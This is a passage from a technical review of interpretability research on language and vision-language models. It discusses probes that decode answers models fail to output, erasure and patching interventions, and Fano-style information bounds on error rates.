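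Karim and colleagues report their linear probe's accuracy on binding errors, with filler that contained the competing word. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, where a blind guess would be right about 2% of the time:

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe, embedding layer | Probe, middle layer | Probe, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEY1 | 256 | 20.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
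| KEY1 | 512 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First value | 256 | 6.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First value | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

A probe on the embedding layer should score at chance, because the vector there encodes only the open bracket. The low scores in the middle layer suggest that the correct word reaches the answer position late in the network. They could also mean that the probe was too weak to find it earlier, since Karim and colleagues trained each probe on about 400 prompts for only 100 gradient steps.

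Even the lowest final-layer score, 12.4%, is well above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 16% based on about 400 test errors. The model's output nevertheless strongly favored wrong words. In another run of the KEY1 task with 512 tokens of filler, the highest wrong-word logit was on average 7.26 above the correct word's, which corresponds to a probability about 1,400 times as high.

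However, exceeding 2% is weak evidence that the model had the answer. The KEY1 template mentions only two candidate words, apple and banana. If the hidden state recorded that both had appeared but not which key each belonged to, a probe could still guess correctly half the time. With the same information in the first-value task, it would be right a third of the time, close to the 35.4% observed. The 73.9% is clearly above one half, but the filler makes banana appear many more times than apple, so a probe could choose the word that appeared less often.

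The results therefore show that the word is decodable, but not that the model had linked it to the right key. One could test for that link by repeating both words equally often in the filler and asking about KEY2 in half the prompts. If the model had recorded the two words without their keys, a probe would then be at most 50% accurate.

Accuracy also varied between runs of the same condition. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right on 10.7% of KEY1 prompts in one set of 800 and on 20.0% in another. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce that difference. Karim and colleagues say the candidate words can differ slightly between experiments, which may affect how hard the task is.

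This kind of decoding result shows that a linear probe trained on labelled examples can recover the word from the hidden state, but not that the network, whose output matrix is fixed, could have used that information.

### Finding the right place in a long prompt

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar gap with long prompts, which they called "know but don't tell" in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*. They gave models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a list of 100 random keys with their values and asked for the value of one key. In a second task, the models got 30 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the vector at the last position in the prompt.

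At the best layer, the probes almost always identified the right key-value pair, even when the model gave a wrong answer or said that the information was missing. On the document task, they were also more accurate than the model wherever the relevant document appeared in the prompt, though they needed deeper layers to locate it when it was in the middle. The model answered correctly less often at positions where probe accuracy peaked in deeper layers.

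But these probes predicted the position of the relevant item, such as pair 37, while the model had to output its contents. The values were random 128-bit identifiers, each 32 hexadecimal digits long, so a model could find the right pair and still get one digit wrong. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating information and quoting it are different abilities. Reporting the best layer for each position also favours the probes, because the model gets only one attempt.

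### Recognising an answer the model never gives

In the studies above, the answer was in the prompt. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for facts stored in a model's weights, using about 1,700 questions such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle.

Mutual information cannot show whether a model has learned a fact, because a hidden state that identifies the question also determines the correct answer, even in a model that never learned it. Gekhman and colleagues instead score a set of correct and incorrect answers to a question and define knowledge as the fraction of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They call knowledge hidden when a score based on the model's internal states ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

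For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's hidden state after a question and a proposed answer, and predicted whether the answer was right. The probe was trained on other questions, so it couldn't simply memorise the answers. The study compared this score with three output-based scores: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct.

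One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It never produced the correct answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the "True" score in five, and the probe in all eight.

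The probe did better than every output-based score for all three models and all four types of question. It beat the best of these scores by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced the correct answer. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

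This is good evidence that models can recognise some answers they almost never produce. It doesn't show that the answer was in the hidden state from which the model generated its reply, because the probe read a different state, computed after the model had processed the proposed answer. The "True" score was also always the best of the three output-based scores, so the models could often express in reply to one question what they failed to produce in reply to another.

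The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the output-based scores did not. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the options.

### Signs that an answer is missing

Other studies decode a signal that the model lacks an answer. This differs from decoding a correct answer, because a model can encode that a question is unanswerable without encoding a correct answer.

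Kim and colleagues gave a passage and a question about it to models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. For each layer, they measured how much the passage helped the model predict the words of the question, then added the results across layers. Low totals tended to indicate that the passage did not contain the answer, and the method detected unanswerable questions better than the alternatives they tested. The measure does not use the correct answer, so it can't show that a model had the answer but failed to give it.

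Unlike usable information as Xu and colleagues define it, the totals can be negative (some were as low as −7.7), because they are decoded only with the model's fixed output head. The instructions also affected how well the totals separated answerable from unanswerable questions. In a sample of 100 examples with the prompt "Is this question answerable?", the averages were almost identical for answerable (0.322) and unanswerable (0.321) questions.

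Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, claim that models detect uncertainty but fail to express it. They found that hidden states differed clearly between 500 factual questions, 2,000 impossible ones, and a set of obscure or misleading questions that models usually get wrong. They defined the model's uncertainty signal as the direction from the average hidden state for factual questions to the average for uncertain ones. Along this direction in Qwen-2.5, the obscure questions were much closer to the impossible ones than to the factual ones.

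The paper's strongest evidence that the signal doesn't reach the output comes from Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Its confidence in its output was almost the same for factual, obscure and impossible questions (0.269, 0.266 and 0.270). But in Llama-3.1-8B, confidence fell by about half, from 0.047 for factual questions to 0.024 for obscure ones and 0.022 for impossible ones, so some of the signal did reach the output.

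They also report that the uncertainty direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction that would make words such as "unsure" more likely, which supports the idea that the signal does not lead to hedging. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that the output is insensitive to the uncertainty direction. In their control experiment, small changes along it affected the output about as much as small changes in a random direction. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, the sensitivities were 5.85 and 5.98.

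Ruscio and Thompson also say that uncertain inputs have two to three times the intrinsic dimensionality of factual ones, meaning that nearby hidden states spread out in more directions. But the values for language models in their table give ratios of only 1.3 to 1.6. The uncertain and factual sets also contain different kinds of question, so a classifier that separates them may be responding to wording or topic rather than to the model's uncertainty.

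### Models that see

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show the same pattern. In one test in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), objects' vertical positions in the picture conflicted with their distance from the viewer. A probe on the model's representations of the objects predicted their depth correctly in 99.0% of examples, while the model's answers were correct in 42.8%. The probe was not applied to the state from which the model produced its answer, so the information may have been lost before reaching that state. In a separate experiment, probes on that state predicted the correct answer letter with up to 91.3% accuracy.

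*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring how many individual failures involve a decodable answer. It examines cases where a picture showed an unfamiliar number of some feature and the model gave the familiar number. A nonlinear probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of these cases for a 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the remaining cases, this test provides no evidence that the model had counted correctly. Checking many layers also gives the probe several chances to succeed, although the study counted only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out examples.

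Other studies make similar claims without decoding the answer:

- *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares hidden states for a blue banana and a yellow one. The states are about as far apart when the model wrongly says "yellow" as when it is right, which the study takes as evidence that the model encoded "blue". But different inputs almost always produce different hidden states, and a distance does not show what the difference represents.
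- *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) finds that deep layers often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong. This shows where the model looked, but not what it extracted.
- *To See or To Please* (2026) replaces images with blank ones. In 28.1% of the pairs it tests, a linear probe can tell the blank image from the real one with at least 99% accuracy, yet the model makes up an answer. Here the model fails to act on the fact that there is nothing to see.

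Vision studies also need to check that a probe isn't relying only on the question. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) trains a second probe on hidden states computed without the picture, which shows how well a probe can guess from the question alone. Like *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), it treats a successful probe as insufficient evidence that the model uses the information.

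### Answers in the model's own scores

A trained probe can always learn something that the network's own output layer does not compute. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, address this by also looking for the answer in the network's own scores. They gave Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters logic problems whose answers were evenly split among true, false and unknown. They took the model's prediction to be the label with the highest total log-probability, including the tag that closes the answer.

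By this measure, the models performed at chance. On problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, the 9-billion-parameter model predicted "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000. A linear probe on the model's internal state just before the answer was right on 83.0% of the same problems, and on 97.2% of problems like those in its training set. Probes trained on random labels did no better than chance.

This shows a gap more clearly than the KEY1 comparison does, because both figures come from the same problems and the output hardly varies. Because it varies so little, the output contains less than 0.01 nats of information about the answer in this sample, while the probe's accuracy implies at least 0.5 nats in the hidden state.

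Yan and colleagues then added one constant to the score for "true" and another to the score for "false". They chose the constants so that predictions on a separate set of unlabelled problems split evenly among the three labels. In one problem whose answer was "true", the original scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 and 1.55 to the first two changed them to −2.64 and −4.63, so "true" had the highest score.

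On the problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, this correction raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2%. It fixed 371 wrong predictions and made 102 correct ones wrong. Balancing the labels alone could not have produced this gain, because predictions unrelated to the answers would still be right a third of the time. The scores must already have contained information about individual problems, which a general preference for "unknown" had hidden. The abstract reports gains of 9 to 34 points for Qwen3.5 models, but the smallest model gained only 4.8 points on these problems.

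The correction left accuracy well below the probe's 83.0%, so much of what the probe decoded could not be recovered from the scores this way. The probe was also trained on labelled problems of the same general kind, and its lower accuracy on unfamiliar vocabulary suggests it relied partly on patterns specific to its training data. The correction needed no labels, but it required knowing that the three answers were equally common.

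Yan and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that many apparent reasoning failures "are merely expression failures masking intact internal logic", because 60.2% accuracy on a three-way choice still leaves many wrong answers. The test also compared fixed answer strings and did not let the models reason in writing, so they might do better in ordinary use. However, written reasoning does not always produce the correct answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that hidden states from failed reasoning can still lead to the correct answer when researchers copy them into another run.

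## Intervention studies: whether decodable information drives the output

Intervention studies go further than decoding because they change what the network computes. Researchers mainly erase a property from the hidden state, patch in activations from a different run, or edit the prompt. If the output then changes in the expected way, this is evidence that the network uses the information. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, since the network may hold a second copy of the information or the intervention may have missed it. The claim that an answer is present but not used is therefore hard to confirm this way, because it predicts no change.

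### Properties the training task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether a network encodes only what its task requires. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. A second version contained only singular subjects, and a third contained only singular objects.

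A probe recovered tense about equally well whether or not the training data had varied in tense. For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after training only on past-tense data and 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data (chance was 50%). Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, starting from random vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, past-tense training made almost no difference (63.1% against 63.8%).

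They also trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still identify which strings contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded the "c" less well, which suggests that spare capacity lets networks retain irrelevant information.

### Erasing a property from the hidden state

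These experiments did not test whether the extra information affected the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did so by erasing a property and checking whether the network got worse at its task. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden state.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on, by projecting every hidden state onto the space where they are zero.
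3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the edited states to the rest of the network and measure how its output changes.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each partly predict the same property.

Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical properties from BERT's final layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT's accuracy was 94% before any erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

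| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
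| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

They found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties, a rank correlation would have had to reach about 0.9 to be statistically significant. Raw probe accuracies are also hard to compare. For example, the 93.5% for named entities is only 7 points better than always guessing the most common label. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats that guess, the correlation with the drop in word prediction is 0.77. If we keep raw probe accuracy but measure each effect against random removal, the correlation is 0.58.

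Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model can leave decodable information unused. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. BERT may still have used it in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word to be predicted and erased phrase starts from one layer at a time, erasure at layers 5 and 7 had the largest effect, though it was small.

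The dependency result shows how destructive INLP can be. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing. With the word hidden, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the vector has, and accuracy was 4.67% for both the real and the random erasure.

#### Smaller edits

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection can replace many rounds of INLP. This method, mean projection, removes the directions that separate the labels' average hidden states.

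*LEACE* (2023) showed that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every label. The LEACE method makes these averages equal while moving the hidden states as little as possible. It rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions correlated with the labels, and then undoes the rescaling. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions, while INLP removed 360.

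The choice of method changes the conclusions. In that experiment, erasing part of speech had its largest effect at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with INLP. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six original BERT experiments with all three methods. These are their word-prediction accuracies, starting from 94.1%:

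| Property erased | INLP | Random directions, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so it gave no evidence that BERT used them. The original study, which removed fewer directions, had found the opposite. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than their random controls for all three properties, which is evidence that BERT uses them. But the estimated damage from removing dependency labels fell from 85 points to between 7 and 15.

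LEACE does so little damage that researchers can apply it at every layer. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have overstated how much the model relied on part of speech.

#### Correlated features

The usual objection to erasure is that it also removes anything correlated with the property, such as word position when the property is grammatical role. Probes have the same weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a part-of-speech probe may be detecting word frequency instead.

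To test whether erasing labels had also removed other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. With coarse part of speech, accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%. With dependency labels it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure must have removed other useful information. They acknowledge that even full recovery does not rule out such damage, because the retrained model may use the labels to compensate.

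Another reply is to protect the features that matter for the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, an erasure method that preserves the covariance between the hidden state and the task label. This helps only when the erased property differs from the task label, and in the KEY1 task the property to be erased is the correct answer itself.

Erasure can mislead in both directions, as the earlier network shows. That network ignores the perfect feature f₁ and follows f₂, which is right 90% of the time. V is +1 or −1, and the output is the sign of f₂.

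INLP first removes f₁, the best predictor of V. A new classifier can still predict V from f₂, so INLP removes f₂ too, and the output falls to chance. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network had used f₁.

LEACE sets f₁ to zero and subtracts 0.8f₁ from f₂. This makes f₂ equal to 0.2V where it was right and −1.8V where it was wrong. A linear probe now finds no information about V, but the sign of f₂ has not changed, so the output is still right 90% of the time. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network did not use information about V, although its output relied entirely on f₂.

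### Patching activations from another run

Activation patching replaces part of a network's state with values from a different prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe it with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
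3. Check whether the model now says "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If patching a component changes the model's answer about where a landmark is, the component probably matters for recalling that location. However, a component's activation contains many features, so researchers often patch only one direction within it.

#### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction can create an effect that the network does not normally produce. Suppose a component's state consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and −1 for a prompt about the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the answer to "Paris", but it is 0 for both prompts, so the states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

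A researcher patches the diagonal direction, which weights both numbers equally. The prompts differ along this direction because of the first number. Matching the Colosseum state to the Eiffel Tower state along the diagonal means adding (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the model outputs "Paris". But patching the whole component would give (1, 0), and the model would still output "Rome".

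*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports such a direction in a real model, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Patching this direction in an MLP (the feed-forward step of a layer) reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%.

*Whose Effect Is It?* also reports a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues consider another reading, in which the component has two active directions whose effects normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to be common. They do not reject the technique. For the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream that did represent the names' positions, and they confirmed its role with further experiments. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component is a simple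 check, because patching the whole component does not activate a dormant direction.

#### Patching in the KEY1 and first-value tasks

Karim and colleagues patched whole attention and MLP outputs, which avoids this particular illusion. They used about 160 pairs of prompts per model, with 256 tokens of filler. Both prompts in a pair had the same keys and words in the same positions. The "clean" prompt had random filler, while the "corrupt" one had filler that repeated the competing word and led the model to choose it.

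They copied one component's output from the clean run into the corrupt run. They then measured how much this closed the gap between the two runs in the correct word's margin over its competitor. A score of 1 would mean full recovery, and a negative score means that the patch made things worse. These are the highest attention score and the lowest MLP score among the last eight layers of each model:

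| Model | Task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | KEY1 | +0.18 (layer 33) | −0.20 (layer 35) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First value | +0.23 (layer 21) | −0.10 (layer 25) |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | First value | +0.36 (layer 25) | −0.19 (layer 25) |

Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention layers restore the right answer and late MLPs corrupt it. The attention scores support the claim about attention layers, although no single component closed more than about a third of the gap.

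The MLP scores do not support the second half. A score of −0.20 means the clean run's MLP output was worse for the correct word than the output it replaced. If this MLP had caused the failure, replacing its output with the clean version should have helped. This may be because the last MLP weakens whichever word is ahead, which in the clean run is the correct one. The sign of the score also varies between layers. Qwen's MLPs at layers 30 and 31 scored +0.07 and +0.08, and five of Llama's last eight MLPs had positive scores.

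The attention results also suggest that part of the failure lies in what attention brought to the answer position, which complicates the claim that the answer reached the hidden state but did not affect the output. Because both prompts in a pair have the same correct answer, the experiment cannot distinguish whether the patch added information about that answer or removed interference from the competitor. Pairs that differed only in the KEY1 word would be more informative, because a patch that made the model output the other prompt's word would show that the patched component carries the answer.

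Each attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. Karim and colleagues also tested two of Gemma's heads in 159 pairs. Removing head 2 in layer 25 raised the correct word's margin by 0.51 logits, so this head had been favouring the competitor. Removing head 3 in layer 22, which they call an "anti-recency" head, lowered the margin by 0.32, so it had been favouring the correct word. Patching in the clean output of either head closed part of the gap (0.17 and 0.12). Karim and colleagues report no figures for other heads, so it is unclear how unusual these two are.

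### Restating the answer in the prompt

The third kind of intervention edits the input without changing the network. Removing the evidence from the input gives the pseudo-prior. In their checkpointing experiments, Karim and colleagues instead added evidence by restating the correct key and value every 128 tokens in the filler before the question.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 on the KEY1 task, and from 0% to 76.3% on the first-value task. With 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 0% to 85.3% on the KEY1 task but only from 0% to 0.3% on the first-value task.

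Karim and colleagues attribute the Llama failure to gating, meaning that the model no longer output any candidate word. But even with the restatements, the correct word's logit was on average 1.35 below that of the best wrong candidate. The model therefore usually ranked a wrong candidate above the correct word, which gating alone can't explain.

The successes show that the models can answer when the evidence is close to the question, but not that the original KEY1 line had reached the hidden state and gone unread. Each restatement is new evidence, so a model that had completely lost the original line could copy the answer from the nearest restatement. The results would be the same whether the model had lost the original answer, had never read it, or had encoded it too weakly to outweigh the competing answer.

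Karim and colleagues defined two controls but did not report results for either. One inserts an irrelevant statement in the same format, to test whether the formatting alone helps. The other restates the competing word, which should steer the model towards the wrong answer if it follows the content. These controls would help explain why checkpointing works, but they would not show what happened to the original line. A better test would hold the restatements fixed and change the word in the original line, to see whether that line still affects the output.

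Restating may help with more than distance. In a more natural task with randomly ordered options, Gemma-2-9b-it was right on 33% of prompts without filler or restatements, partly because it declined to answer 49% of them. With restatements, it was right on every prompt. Its accuracy without restatements rose as the filler got longer, reaching 82% at 2,048 tokens.

### Comparing probes with causal effects

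Recent studies have compared probes and interventions on the same networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the two methods gave different results in vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the same positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

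High probe accuracy at every layer can't show where that information affects the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports perfect probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, but intervening had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the direction used for the intervention narrowed the search only to layers 0 to 15.

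A probe can also combine features that the network uses with features that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) studied a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many features, most inactive at any one time. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among the most important to the model. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe had therefore found some information that drives the output, but its weights alone did not show which features carried it.

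*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a design that could be adapted to the KEY1 task. The design asks a model whether one thing causes another, then reverses the question, and compares a probe's output with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run. It then tests the direction that separates the two questions, either by removing it from the hidden state or by swapping the two questions' values along it.

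Karim and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the directions their probe reads. They could replace the part of the final hidden state that encodes "apple" with the corresponding part from a prompt whose answer is "cherry", and check whether the logit for "cherry" rises. Only normalisation and the output matrix come after this state, so they could calculate the effect on every logit directly. A rise would show that the output matrix can read the swapped information, but a swap along chosen directions would also need Makelov and colleagues' check for dormant directions.

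## What an information budget implies about the error rate

Some researchers try to infer a model's error rate from an amount of information, such as the amount in its output or a divergence between two sets of probabilities. The theorems they rely on mostly show that too little information makes errors unavoidable. Whether a model with enough information avoids errors depends on how it turns that information into an answer.

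### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality gives the lowest error rate compatible with a given amount of information in the output. Let E be 1 when the output Y differs from the correct answer V and 0 when they match, and let ε be the error rate. Someone who has seen Y could identify V in two steps, by learning whether Y is wrong and, if it is, which other answer is right. The remaining entropy is the sum over the two steps:

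H(V|Y) = H(E|Y) + ε H(V|Y, E=1).

The first term is at most h(ε), the entropy of Ber(ε), because seeing Y cannot increase the average uncertainty about E. The second is at most ε ln(M − 1), because a wrong output leaves M − 1 candidates. If the M answers are equally likely, H(V) is ln M, so

I(V;Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1).

The right-hand side falls steadily from ln M to 0 as the error rate rises from 0 to 1 − 1/M, the error rate of blind guessing. Each amount of information therefore has a minimum error rate, which we can find numerically. For 50 answers and an error rate of 57.3%, the right-hand side is 3.91 − 0.68 − 2.23 = 1.00 nats. So if at most 1 nat about a 50-way answer reaches the output, at least 57% of the answers are wrong.

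| Information in the output, 50 answers (nats) | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 3.91 | 0% |

Replacing h(ε) with its maximum, ln 2, and ln(M − 1) with ln M gives a simpler bound, ε ≥ 1 − (I(V;Y) + ln 2)/ln M. This bound is also 57% when I(V;Y) is 1 nat.

Karim and colleagues show that the inequality cannot be tightened when all answers are equally likely. A model reaches the minimum error rate if and only if all its outputs are equally reliable and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong words. For two-way classification, *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) likewise finds that every point on Fano's curve is attainable.

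When some answers are more common than others, the minimum error rate given by Fano's inequality may be unattainable, as Ho and Verdú point out in *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability*. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the output contains no information about which is correct. The best strategy is to give the most common answer every time, which is wrong half the time. Fano's inequality, in the form H(V|Y) ≤ h(ε) + ε ln(M − 1), guarantees only that the error rate is at least 39%.

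#### Why a model can do worse than the minimum

If we keep the two entropy terms instead of replacing them with their limits, the inequality becomes an equation:

I(V;Y) = [ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)] + [h(ε) − H(E|Y)] + ε [ln(M − 1) − H(V|Y, E=1)].

The first bracket is Fano's bound, and the other two are the slack terms for unevenly reliable outputs and unevenly spread errors.

Suppose the answer is equally likely to be any of 50 words. A model is always right on 25 of them, and on the other 25 it outputs a random wrong word from the same group. Its error rate is 50%, which requires at least 1.27 nats of information about the answer. An observer can also tell from each output whether it is right, which adds 0.69 nats, and a wrong output leaves 24 candidates instead of 49, which adds another 0.36. The output contains 2.32 nats in total. With that much information, the error rate could be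 as low as 26%, about half the model's actual rate.

To predict errors from the inequality, a researcher needs to find an upper limit on the information without comparing outputs with correct answers. In the earlier example with 800 trials, the upper limit on used information was 1.95 nats, which implies an error rate of at least 34%. But the table used to calculate that limit already shows that the model was wrong 74.5% of the time.

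### An accuracy ceiling for multi-hop questions

One possible source of an independent limit is the output's own entropy, since an output cannot contain more information about the answer than it has entropy. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, apply this idea to questions that require a chain of facts from different parts of a text, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. They call the entropy of the answer given the question and the text the demand, β, and the entropy of the output the capacity, C. With both in bits and all answers equally likely, Fano's inequality gives

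accuracy ≤ (C + 1)/β.

This is the simpler bound above, written as a ceiling on accuracy. For a 50-way answer, β is 5.64 bits. If C is 1.44 bits (1 nat), accuracy can be at most 43%, which matches the minimum error rate of 57%.

The definition of β causes a problem in these tests. The prompt contains all the facts needed to answer the question, so it determines the answer. β is therefore zero, and the theorem places no limit on accuracy. Wan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the prompt leaves all the answers about equally likely. Under that assumption, however, a model that relies only on the prompt could do no better than chance, no matter how much text it wrote.

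Wan and colleagues do not measure either entropy. They assume that demand grows with the length of the text, L, and the number of reasoning steps, k (their hops), according to

β = β₀ + αLγᵏ⁻¹.

The fit then uses the values of C, β₀, α and γ that bring the curve as close as possible to the model's scores. Each prompting method has 24 average scores, one for each combination of four hop counts and six text lengths. Multiplying C + 1, β₀ and α by the same factor leaves the curve unchanged, so the scores cannot determine the capacity in bits. The fit also can't test whether the curve is an upper limit on the scores, because it allows scores above the curve.

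With chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen3-14B's F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell on four-hop questions from 0.98 with 500 tokens of text to 0.09 with 10,000. On one-hop questions it fell only from 1.00 to 0.96. Splitting each question into single-hop questions, with a separate call to the model for each, raised the average score on questions with two to four hops from 0.73 to 0.86. This is good evidence that long chains of facts are hard to follow in long texts. It does not show that limited output capacity is the cause, since shorter questions may be easier for other reasons.

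### Upper limits on the error rate

Someone deciding whether to trust a model would want an upper limit on its error rate. Information does provide one for the best possible decoder, which sees Y and always chooses the most probable answer. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, showed that this decoder's error rate is at most half the remaining entropy in bits:

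minimum error rate ≤ ½ H(V|Y).

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the less likely one has probability p given the output. A decoder that picks the more likely answer is then wrong with probability p. The entropy of Ber(p) is at least 2p bits when p is at most ½, because the entropy curve lies above the straight line between its values at 0 and ½. Averaging over the outputs shows that the error rate is at most half the average remaining entropy in bits. Others found the same result independently, and Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, suggest that Kovalevskij was the first to derive an upper bound of this kind, in 1965.

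Suppose 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain about a fair coin flip. The best decoder is wrong at most 10% of the time, while Fano's inequality puts its error rate at 3.1% or more. Both extremes are possible:

- A signal that matches the coin 96.9% of the time leaves 0.2 bits and gives an error rate of 3.1%.
- A signal that reveals the coin 80% of the time and is blank otherwise also leaves 0.2 bits. The decoder has to guess when the signal is blank, so it is wrong 10% of the time.

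If the signal has only two values, so that it cannot be blank, Hu and Xing's tighter formula lowers the upper limit to 3.8%.

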